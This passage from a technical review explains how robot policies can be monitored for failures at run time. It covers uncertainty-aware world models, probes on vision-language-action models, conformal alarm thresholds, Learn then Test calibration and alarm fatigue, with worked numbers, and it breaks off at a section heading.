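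The world model can make this calculation far too optimistic. In one test, Seo and colleagues trained it on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When they used it to simulate a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The predicted image looked familiar, so a detector that checked only the predicted state would often miss the error.

UNISafe instead examines the transition from one state to the next. Five small networks predict the next latent state from the current state and action, and their disagreement $u$ measures epistemic uncertainty. The system treats any transition with $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure, so the filter avoids it just as it avoids toppling a block. In a car test where the training data contained no failures, this method classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.77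 for a detector based on the predicted state alone.

In the next test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives the outcomes over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance, with no separate noise estimate | 54% | 18% | 28% |

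Using the ensemble variance gave slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore seems useful here, even though the two estimates often rise and fall together in other methods.

A filter without an uncertainty estimate can increase the failure rate. When Seo and colleagues used a diffusion policy for the same task, it failed in 44% of runs with no filter, 51% with the filter for known failures and 15% with UNISafe. However, UNISafe left 28% of its runs unfinished.

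A policy trained with a reward penalty for uncertain actions still failed in 63% of runs, and adding the filter cut this to 26%. Such a policy can take highly uncertain actions whenever the expected reward is large enough, whereas the filter applies a fixed limit on uncertainty.

A real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. The blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement, and replayed actions cannot react to the filter's corrections, so a policy running live might perform differently.

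The uncertainty estimate helps more when the training data contain fewer failures. In the car simulation, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 safe runs with different numbers of random ones. With ten random runs, balanced accuracy was 0.79 without the uncertainty estimate and 0.93 with it. With 1,000 random runs, both versions reached 0.97.

UNISafe sets its threshold from held-out runs. The threshold limits only how often the system flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, and does not guarantee a failure rate. The world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions. If even the safest known action has high uncertainty, an extended version stops the robot, because the filter can no longer predict what any action will do.

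### Detecting failures from a forecast's uncertainty

A world model can also simply raise an alarm, without computing a safety value or choosing a replacement action. Ward, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (March 2026). A technician more than 7,000 miles away controlled their two-armed robot as it plugged in cables in a data centre. The main failure was a dropped cable.

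The world model was trained only on successful runs. It takes recent images from the gripper cameras, joint readings and actions, and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next compressed image. The average of these standard deviations is the uncertainty score. The monitor smooths this score over time and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

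With this score, the monitor detected 95.1% of failures and raised false alarms in about 12% of successful runs. With logpZO, the best competing score, it detected 91.3% of failures. But the test set contained only nine failed and seven successful runs, and the percentages are averages over 32 ways of setting the threshold. The difference of 3.8 percentage points equals about a third of one failed run, so this test is too small to show which score is better.

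In one failed run, the score rose sharply before the cable fell from the grippers. It had also risen during three grasp attempts that the operator broke off harmlessly, probably because such attempts were rare in the training data. The score returned to normal after the cable fell out of view, so a monitor that used only the current score would have cleared its alarm after the failure.

The score also may not rise on unfamiliar inputs, such as a new type of cable, a weakness it shares with Kendall and Gal's learned variances. An ensemble, as in UNISafe, provides a separate check on the forecast.

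### Fitting the forecast into the control period

The forecast must cover at least the time the robot needs to stop. In the earlier braking example this was 0.9 seconds, or 18 steps for a robot that takes 20 actions per second. A planner like PETS that compares 400 action sequences with 20 particles each would need 144,000 predictions, while a monitor that checks only the policy's own plan would need 360. A graphics card can process the particles in parallel, but the steps must run in order, so at 3 milliseconds per step the forecast would take 54 milliseconds.

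Policies that output action chunks pose a further difficulty. A chunk of 16 actions covers only 0.8 seconds at this rate, so the monitor would have to run the policy on predicted images to predict what the robot will do after that. This adds another call to a large network, and the predicted images may contain the world model's errors.

UNISafe learns the safety value beforehand from simulated sequences of up to 30 steps, so at run time it predicts only one step ahead. Updating the latent state and its uncertainty takes less than 100 milliseconds on a standard desktop computer. The Jenga cameras record 15 images per second, or one every 67 milliseconds, so an update that takes the full 100 milliseconds is too slow to process every frame.

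Ward and colleagues' monitor produces more than nine scores per second on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. At nine per second, each score takes 0.11 seconds, more than a quarter of the 0.4-second reaction time in the braking example. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers about 17 cm in those 0.11 seconds. This delay is acceptable for an arm that handles cables slowly, but a fast vehicle would also need a quicker check, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes directly.

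## Learning a failure score from past runs

Forecasting requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings will change. If recordings of earlier runs are available, a monitor can instead learn from them which uncertainty scores or internal features tend to accompany failure.

Some detectors learn from successful runs alone, while others also need failed ones. Successes are easy to get because any usable policy produces them during testing. Failures of a good policy are scarce, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that collecting them is costly and potentially unsafe. A policy can also fail in many ways. Xu and colleagues show a single policy that, in different runs of placing a square on a peg, dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted or never picked it up. Training on failures is most practical in simulation or while a policy is still weak, because failures are plentiful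 then.

### Detectors trained only on successful runs

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, first computes a score, such as logpZO, from the robot's observations, its planned actions or both. It then compares the score with a threshold that varies over the run, which it sets by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. Engineers can replace the score or the threshold separately.

The average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best score in each setting, so an engineer choosing a score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The best scores raised the alarm before an average successful run would have ended. STAC, which compares successive action chunks, nearly always raised its alarm after that point, when a simple timeout could also have detected the failure.

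FAIL-Detect's scores use only the two latest observations, so one odd image can set off an alarm. FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, waits for more evidence. It has two components:

- The first applies random network distillation to the policy's own image embeddings, and its score rises when observations are unfamiliar.
- The second is action-chunk entropy, which rises when the sampled actions are spread out instead of forming a few clear groups.

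FIPER adds up each score $s$ over a sliding window of the last $w$ planning steps:

$$\eta_t = s_t + s_{t-1} + \dots + s_{t-w+1}$$

It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. A green towel in place of a white one may raise the first sum, but this triggers no alarm if the policy still proposes a clear way to fold it. Demonstrators' varied habits may also raise the second sum in a familiar scene without triggering an alarm.

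FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). To cause failures, the tests varied conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting shape of the rope. FIPER learned from 50 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real task. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. FIPER's scores ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair.

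Requiring both signals greatly reduces false alarms but misses some failures. The table shows the averages for three ways of setting the thresholds. The band and the time-varying threshold both change during a run. The band is wide enough to cover most successful runs from start to finish, but the time-varying threshold is set separately at each step, so a successful run has many chances to cross it.

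| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Time-varying | 91% | 65% |
| Both signals | Band | 72% | 84% |
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either signal | Time-varying | 100% | 5% |
| Either signal | Band | 98% | 18% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 43% |

With time-varying thresholds, letting either signal raise an alarm catches every failure, but only because it flags nearly every run. Even the first row, which gives FIPER's main result, may be unsuitable for a robot that handles cheap objects. In the earlier example with plastic cups, a miss takes five minutes of an operator's time and a false alarm takes one. Per 1,000 runs, the operator would spend 250 minutes with no monitor, about 355 with the first row's rates and about 222 with the second row's. With drinking glasses, where a miss takes 30 minutes, the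 first row's rates would take less time than the second's, about 468 minutes compared with 572. False alarms might be rarer in ordinary use, because the tests included deliberately altered scenes.

FIPER trains without failures, but its tuning used them. Its window length and threshold type are the ones that scored best across the five test environments, and that score could be calculated only because the test runs included failures. The competing methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the accuracy of 0.78 may be optimistic for a new task.

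### Training on failures as well

The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learns from both successes and failures, and one detector covers many tasks. It reads the VLA's last internal layer, just before the policy turns the numbers there into actions. A small network called a probe converts this embedding $e_j$ at each step $j$ into an output $q(e_j)$ between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running sum of these outputs:

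$$s_t = q(e_1) + q(e_2) + \dots + q(e_t)$$

A person labels each whole run $i$ as a failure ($y_i = 1$) or a success ($y_i = 0$), without marking when the failure began. Training then minimizes

$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big]$$

The maximum score at step $t$ is $t$, so the loss pushes scores towards $t$ in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. Early steps have the most influence because their outputs are included in every later sum. In a failed run of three steps, raising the first output by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.3, while raising the last by the same amount lowers it by only 0.1. This weighting is odd because many failed runs begin normally.

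The probe has two layers, trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond per decision. The researchers tested it on tasks that were not in its training data, using four combinations of policy and simulator. They scored all runs of a task up to the same step, so elapsed time could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The probe's average AUROC on these unseen tasks was 0.78. On the two policies that output tokens, the average token probability, which measures the policy's confidence in its actions, reached 0.55, compared with 0.77 for the probe. A nearest-neighbour score that also used the failed runs came closer to the probe, at 0.74.

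On a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks, probably because the failures were more varied. In one simulated setting, most failures looked alike. The arm moved unstably and left the camera's view, and the embeddings of failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. Plots of the embeddings from the real runs showed no such region. A probe may therefore transfer well only between tasks that fail in the same way.

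The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that engineers must refit this kind of monitor for each policy because it depends on that policy's internal features. *ActProbe* (2026) adds that these features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which makes transfer between tasks harder, and that closed-source models don't expose them. Its own detector uses only the policy's actions.

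### Combining scores over a run

An average over the whole run can hide a short spike in uncertainty. Suppose a successful run has an entropy of 0.5 throughout, and a failed run of 300 steps has an entropy of 0.4 except for 20 steps around a bad grasp, where it rises to 1.5. The failed run's average is 0.47, so it looks safer than the successful one.

Averaging uncertainty over a whole run can fail to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, a problem that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the averaging trap in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. When they averaged OpenVLA's entropy over each run of the long LIBERO tasks, the AUROC for detecting failures was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Using the highest single value was no better, because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes. Averaging entropy over every 70-step window (about 3.5 seconds) and keeping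 the highest average raised the AUROC to 0.699. Some of this gain may come from run length, because failed runs are longer and contain more windows, which tends to raise the maximum.

Tang and colleagues then weighted the entropy differently when an action reversed direction and gave each of the seven action dimensions its own weight. This raised the AUROC to 0.838. They optimized the weights on labelled successes and failures from the same tasks, so the method now needs failure data. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four task suites, which makes sense because many failures happen during a grasp. Reversals were a less dependable sign of failure, and in two suites they received less weight than steady motion. With settings tuned on a different suite, the AUROC on the long tasks was 0.715, so most of the benefit of the extra weights seems to depend on the task.

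A running sum keeps every spike, but it also grows with time, like STAC's summed score. FIPER compared running sums with sliding windows and found that sums could be more accurate but detected failures much later. The sums did best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, so their accuracy appears to have come mainly from run length. Using only the current score raised false alarms on most successful runs.

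The sensible default is to compute an uncertainty score over a sliding window about as long as one stage of the task, such as a grasp. In a longer window, a short problem would have less effect on the score.

### Making the score consistent along a run

A windowed sum isn't a probability, and neither is SAFE's running sum or even a single output of SAFE's probe. Suppose 30 of 100 runs fail after reaching a certain state. Ignoring the weights that balance failures and successes, an output of $q$ in that state adds $30(1-q) + 70q = 30 + 40q$ to the loss, which is lowest when $q$ is 0. With a squared error, it would add $30(1-q)^2 + 70q^2$, which is lowest when $q$ is 0.3, the failure rate.

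Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use the squared error to train a predictor that outputs a failure probability $p_t$ at every step. They prove that the best possible predictor is a value function, the expected final result given everything that has happened so far. They can therefore train the predictor with temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning.

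The obvious way to train the predictor is to compare each $p_t$ with the final outcome $y$. Temporal-difference learning compares it with the next prediction instead, and uses the outcome only at the last step $T$:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(p_t - p^{\text{old}}_{t+1}\big)^2 + (p_T - y)^2$$

Predictions labeled "old" come from a slightly earlier copy of the network, which keeps training stable. The loss makes predictions consistent along the run. For example, if half of all reaches end in a firm grip with a 10% chance of failure and half in a loose grip with a 50% chance, the prediction during the reach should be 30%.

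Temporal-difference learning also makes better use of scarce data. Suppose ten runs reach a loose grip and five of them fail. Only one of the ten approached the cup from the left, and it succeeded. Training on final outcomes would give an approach from the left a 0% chance of failure. Temporal-difference learning would give it a 50% chance, because it led to a loose grip and half of the runs with a loose grip failed. This is the better estimate if the direction of approach makes no difference once the robot has gripped the cup.

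The table compares the two training methods on unseen tasks, using the recurrent version of SAFE's network, which retains information from earlier steps. The baseline is the approximate Brier score of always predicting the policy's overall failure rate.

| Policy and test | Brier score, constant | Brier score, final outcomes | Brier score, temporal difference | AUROC, final outcomes | AUROC, temporal difference |
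|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.09 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.24 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.15 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Temporal-difference learning gave a better (lower) Brier score in five of the six tests. The AUROC rose clearly in two, hardly changed in two and fell by about four percentage points in two. The method therefore improves the predicted probabilities more reliably than it improves the ranking of runs. UniVLA fails so rarely that a constant prediction would still have had a slightly better Brier score than the trained predictor.

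The same training also made OpenVLA's action probabilities useful for predicting failure. Used directly, they had done little better than chance, as in Godwin's test. One reason is that a policy can be uncertain about things that don't matter, such as whether the empty gripper is open or closed while the arm moves across the table. A recurrent network trained on whole sequences of these probabilities and the outcomes of the runs reached an AUROC of 0.73 on unseen LIBERO tasks. This method doesn't require access to the policy's internal layers.

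The predictors do not transfer to a new environment. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained one on OpenVLA's LIBERO runs and applied it to a real WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored.

### Finding when a failure begins

Labeling whole runs takes little effort, but the labels do not mark the moment of failure. If a robot carries a carrot correctly for 200 steps and then drops it beside the bowl, all 200 steps get the label "failure". *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes this as label noise, which is accurate if the score should detect that something has already gone wrong. If the score should instead predict whether the run will eventually fail, the labels are correct, and with enough data the early steps would get a score equal to the average failure rate.

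The Hide-and-Seek detector answers the second question without labels for individual steps. Its training loss has two parts:

- The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
- Within a failed run, the average score after the steepest rise should exceed the average before it by a set margin.

The first part of the loss lets the network find the most suspicious moment by itself, and the second makes that moment the boundary between normal operation and failure. On unseen LIBERO tasks, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE's probe. On unseen tasks with a real arm, it was 0.91 for handling cubes and 0.97 for kitchen tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for the probe. Failed LIBERO runs last longest, so a network with a memory could satisfy the first part of the loss just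 by counting steps. However, the alarms came close to where another AI model had marked the onset of failure in the videos, so the detector probably does more than count steps.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses human labels of individual moments in only a few runs. Its detector first learns from signs of failure that software can find in unlabelled action chunks, such as contradictory successive chunks, a frozen arm or violent random motion. People then mark when the failure happened in the runs the detector is least certain about. This improved detection of both failed runs and the moments of failure for several VLAs.

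A detector that recognises a failure only as it happens may be too late to prevent it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a detector trained on images of successful and failed runs with a second network, which predicts how the detector's internal representation of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed action. The monitor estimates future risk from that prediction.

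An alarm is more useful if it includes a reason. The system in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* breaks a policy's internal activity into features and links them to properties such as the robot's position or movement. When the activity departs from its usual pattern, the system describes the problem using the features that changed most.

### Severity and unfamiliar kinds of failure

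If failures are labeled only 0 or 1, a missed grasp and a shattered glass count as equally bad. Suppose a robot has a 40% chance of missing a grasp in one situation, which would take an operator one minute to deal with, and a 5% chance of breaking a glass in another, which would take 30 minutes. The failure score is eight times higher in the first situation, but the expected operator time is 0.4 minutes there and 1.5 minutes in the second.

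An engineer could train the predictor on costs instead of failures. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' theory allows this, although they tested only success and failure. But serious accidents are rare. If a robot breaks a glass in one run out of 1,000, a training set of 500 runs will contain no broken glass about 61% of the time, and the predicted cost of breakage will then be zero everywhere. A separate score based on physical quantities such as speed and distance is safer for severe events.

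A classifier can also miss types of failure that are absent from its labels. If it was trained on missed grasps and dropped cups, it has no examples of a robot crushing a paper cup, so its score may stay low when that happens. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason for training on successes alone. But on a new task, their approach can give a high failure score even when the robot is succeeding. In the Hide-and-Seek tests with OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on unseen ones, even though this version also used embeddings from failed runs.

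Engineers can estimate how well a classifier will detect new kinds of failure by leaving one type, such as dropped objects, out of the training data and measuring how many of those failures it still catches. If it catches few, they have reason to keep an unfamiliarity score running alongside it, even though this causes more false alarms.

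## Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score has no effect on the robot until an engineer chooses the value that triggers an alarm. An obvious choice is a value that only 1% of the steps in successful runs exceed. But a run of 200 steps has 200 chances to exceed it. If the steps were independent, the chance of a false alarm in a successful run would be

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so the true rate is usually lower, but the engineer can't tell how much lower from the 1% alone. Allowing each step 0.05% would keep the total at or below 10% however correlated the scores are. But if they are strongly correlated, the resulting threshold is much higher than necessary, and the monitor misses failures it could have caught.

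### Ranking the highest scores of successful runs

Conformal prediction avoids the problem by treating a whole run as one observation. The engineer sets aside $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the score and writes down only the highest score of each. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so the correlation between steps no longer matters. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, where

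$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 50 runs and a target of 10%, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum. If the next successful run is exchangeable with the 50, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if its maximum is among the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

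With ten runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, because the next run's maximum has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten earlier ones. For a 5% target, the formula gives the 11th smallest of ten maxima, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 1% target needs at least 99 successful runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five calibration runs on a real robot, too few for a 10% threshold, so it aimed for 50% there and reported no real false-alarm rate.

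The ranking has to exclude failed runs, because their high scores raise the threshold. In the same paper's simulations, a monitor that updated its threshold after every run, including failures, flagged only 29% of failing runs by their end. When it updated the threshold only after successful runs, it flagged 94%, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%.

Engineers can set a timeout in much the same way, with elapsed time as the score. *EgoOddball* set one at the 95th percentile of successful run lengths for three simulated tasks. The timeout caught 99% of failures in block stacking with 3.5% false alarms, but only 56% in block sorting with 16% false alarms. A timeout can go off only after most successful runs would have finished, whereas FIPER raised at least three quarters of its correct alarms before that point on every task.

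### Bands that change during a run

To avoid false alarms, a constant threshold has to be above the highest uncertainty score of a normal run. Suppose the score of successful runs is usually about 0.1 while the arm carries a cup and about 0.5 while it grasps one. A threshold of 0.7 prevents false alarms during the grasp, but it misses a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 while the arm carries the cup.

A band follows the usual course of the score instead. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* builds one by splitting the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the mean score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $w_t$ at each step. For each run $j$ in the second group, the engineer computes its largest deviation from the mean, measured in units of that spread:

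$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}, \qquad \text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$$

The number $h$ comes from ranking the $D_j$, just as the constant threshold came from ranking the maxima. If the spread is 0.05 while the arm carries the cup and 0.1 during the grasp, $h = 2$ gives thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7. Each $D_j$ covers a whole run, so the limit on false alarms also applies to the whole run. In FIPER's tests, by contrast, thresholds were set separately for each step, and many successful runs crossed them.

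Only the second group counts towards the smallest rate the engineer can guarantee. If 25 of 50 runs are used to compute the mean and spread, that rate rises from 1/51 to 1/26. The band also depends on elapsed time. A robot that grasps a few seconds late can trigger a false alarm, because its score is normal for grasping but the threshold at that moment is low.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a running product for robots that work without clear starts and ends. The product starts at 1, and at each step the monitor multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 during normal operation. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ during normal operation is at most $\alpha$. To keep that chance at or below 10%, the alarm goes off when the product reaches 10. Suppose each normal step has at most a 20% chance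 of a high score, whatever happened before. The factor could then be 1.5 for a high score and 0.875 for any other, and six high scores in a row from the start would bring the product to 11.4. It is hard to guarantee that the 20% limit holds whatever happened before, because high scores tend to come in clusters.

### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over runs, so it may not hold for one particular set. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives this as the reason its own false-alarm rates slightly missed the target. The error can be large when the calibration set is small. If an engineer uses 50 runs to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, the true rate has about a 43% chance of exceeding 10% and about an 11% chance of exceeding 15%. Using the 49th smallest maximum as the threshold instead of the 46th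 cuts the 43% chance to about 3%, but the higher threshold also misses more failures.

The 10% false alarm rate does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. If the score were a random number, the method would still produce 10% false alarms, and if failed runs were as long as successful ones, the monitor would catch about 10% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that a guarantee on detection requires either failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions.

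The guarantee does not apply to the particular run in progress either. If 80% of a robot's work involves opaque mugs and 20% involves glass tumblers, an overall rate of 10% could mean 2.5% for the mugs and 40% for the tumblers. The guarantee also covers only runs that resemble the calibration runs. Lee and Har set their threshold on ordinary LIBERO runs and kept it for altered ones, but they claim the guarantee only for the ordinary runs.

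*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) draws ten candidate action chunks from the VLA π0. For each one, a network predicts an upper limit on its distance from the action an expert would have taken, and the robot carries out the candidate with the lowest limit. On held-out demonstrations, the uncorrected limits held for 89.4% of candidates. Conformal prediction added 0.020 to every limit, which brought the share to the intended 90%.

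Lyu and colleagues state that this guarantee applies to one sampled candidate, but not to the candidate the system selects or to a whole run. Picking the lowest of ten predictions favours candidates whose distance the network has underestimated. Even without that effect, a limit that fails 10% of the time would fail about 20 times in a run of 200 decisions. Choosing the lowest prediction raised the success rate from 56% to 73%, but conformal prediction contributed nothing to that gain, because its correction is the same for all ten candidates and never changes which one the robot chooses.

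### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

To limit missed failures as well, the engineer needs recordings of failures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method that can limit several error rates at once. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. The engineer chooses the targets, for example at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught before they begin.
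2. For each candidate threshold, the engineer counts the errors in the calibration runs and asks how likely so few errors would be if the true rate only just broke the target. This probability is the p-value. With two targets, the larger of the two p-values counts.
3. The engineer accepts the thresholds whose p-values are small enough and picks any one of them. If there are none, the method abstains, and the engineer knows that the data do not support the targets.

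Testing more thresholds raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. By the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 20 independent tests with a 10% error chance each produce at least one error 88% of the time. Dividing the 10% by the number of thresholds is safe but strict. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division by having the engineer choose the order of the tests before looking at the data and stop at the first threshold that fails.

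With two targets, good thresholds lie somewhere in the middle, because a low one causes false alarms and a high one misses failures. The engineer can therefore start the sequence at several points and divide the permitted error among them. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a related version of the procedure on image classification with two error limits, it exceeded a limit in 10% of trials, the share they had allowed.

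### How VLA-TuG learns to predict failures

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* applies Learn then Test to a robot monitor called VLA-TuG. The monitor takes embeddings from inside the policy, averaged separately over the two camera images and the instruction. A small recurrent network turns them into a failure score and a predicted failure type.

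VLA-TuG's training labels depend on when each failure began. Google's Gemini model marked when the mistake first became apparent in the video of each failed run, for about one cent per run. VLA-TuG then trains on failed runs only up to that moment. The researchers reasoned that later images would teach the network to recognise failures that had already happened.

The test used LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, with tasks the monitor had not been trained on. The table gives the early detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that flagged runs at random from the start would get 20%.

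| Steps of a failed run labelled "failure" | New tasks | New combinations of familiar parts | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset, later steps left out | 40% | 47% | 39% |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the onset, later steps left out | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| All steps | 38% | 31% | 22% |
| From 2.4 seconds before the onset to the end | 31% | 25% | 17% |

SAFE's recurrent detector, which labels all steps, reached 40%, 41% and 30% in the same three tests. On a real arm with an unseen task, VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE 25%. VLA-TuG's small lead disappeared when the researchers moved every failure onset one second later. Stopping the labels at the onset therefore seems to help most when the new tasks differ a lot from the old ones, but the evidence comes from simulation.

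The monitor takes little time to run. On LIBERO-X, a chunk of eight actions lasts 400 milliseconds, and the policy needs 54 milliseconds to produce it. The monitor adds 0.12 milliseconds on a GPU or 0.9 milliseconds on a CPU. Training the monitor takes about seven seconds, and setting the threshold takes less than two milliseconds.

Its guesses at the type of failure are only moderately useful. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, when the first alarm was raised, its top three guesses included the right type 56 to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. The researchers showed a few runs in which a correction based on the guess let the robot complete the task, but they did not measure how often such corrections work.

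### When no threshold qualifies

VLA-TuG tests 181 thresholds from 40 starting points with a total permitted error of 10%, so each p-value must be at most 0.0025. The targets are a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and an early-detection rate of at least 35%. With 80 successful and 100 failed calibration runs, a threshold qualifies only if it causes at most six false alarms (7.5%) and catches at least 50 failures early (50%).

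The researchers trained and calibrated the monitor in 14 experiments on LIBERO-X with different held-out tasks or random seeds. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target that Learn then Test could certify in at least half the experiments. The table compares it with the simple ranking of maxima.

| Method | False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Experiments with a threshold | False alarms, seen tasks | Caught early, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Caught early, unseen tasks |
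|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test | 10% | None certified | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| Learn then Test | 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 39.2% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| Learn then Test | 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Learn then Test | 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |
| Ranked maxima | 10% | None | 14 of 14 | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Ranked maxima | 20% | None | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |

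On seen tasks, Learn then Test met both targets in every experiment where it returned a threshold. Ranked maxima met a 10% false-alarm target in 57% of experiments, which is close to what the theory predicts for calibration sets of this size, although the paper presents it as a false sense of safety. Their average false-alarm rate was 9.3%, within the target, as the conformal guarantee requires.

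Neither method has a guarantee on unseen tasks. With a 20% target, Learn then Test kept the false-alarm rate within the target in 71% of certified experiments, while ranked maxima did so in 21% of all experiments. Most of Learn then Test's advantage seems to come from the safety margin, because ranked maxima with a 10% target performed almost the same as Learn then Test with a 20% target on both seen and unseen tasks. An engineer who can't collect failures could therefore get a similar monitor by setting a stricter conformal target, but would have no certified detection rate and no warning if the target was out of reach.

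The warning requires many runs. Each LIBERO-X calibration set contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures, but each real-arm set had only 12 to 14 successes. Even with no false alarms in 14 successes, the p-value for a 20% target is $0.8^{14}$, or 0.044, far above 0.0025. The test therefore excludes the real arm.

### How often an alarm is true

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the run will fail. This depends on the detection rate $d$, the false-alarm rate $f$ and also the share of runs that fail, $\pi$. By Bayes' rule,

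$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 runs with a monitor that catches 80% of failures and has 10% false alarms.

| Runs that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

As the policy improves, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms are therefore false. If 2% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half the alarms to be true. A conformal threshold for that rate needs at least 61 successful calibration runs.

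Certified limits on $d$ and $f$ also give a lower limit on the chance that an alarm is true. For VLA-TuG with the targets of 20% and 35%, this limit is 71%, and it held in every certified experiment on seen and unseen tasks. But it depends on the failure rate, and about 58% of the calibration runs were failures. For a policy that fails 5% of the time, the same targets guarantee only an 8% chance that an alarm is true. Even with the rates measured on seen tasks, that chance would be about 23%.

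People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously, a problem called alarm fatigue. If an operator dismisses half of all alarms unchecked, a detection rate of 80% becomes 40% in practice. The number of alarms per hour matters too. A robot that does one-minute tasks and raises a false alarm on 10% of them produces about six false alarms an hour, so someone who supervises ten such robots has to deal with about one every minute.

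### Choosing a threshold by cost

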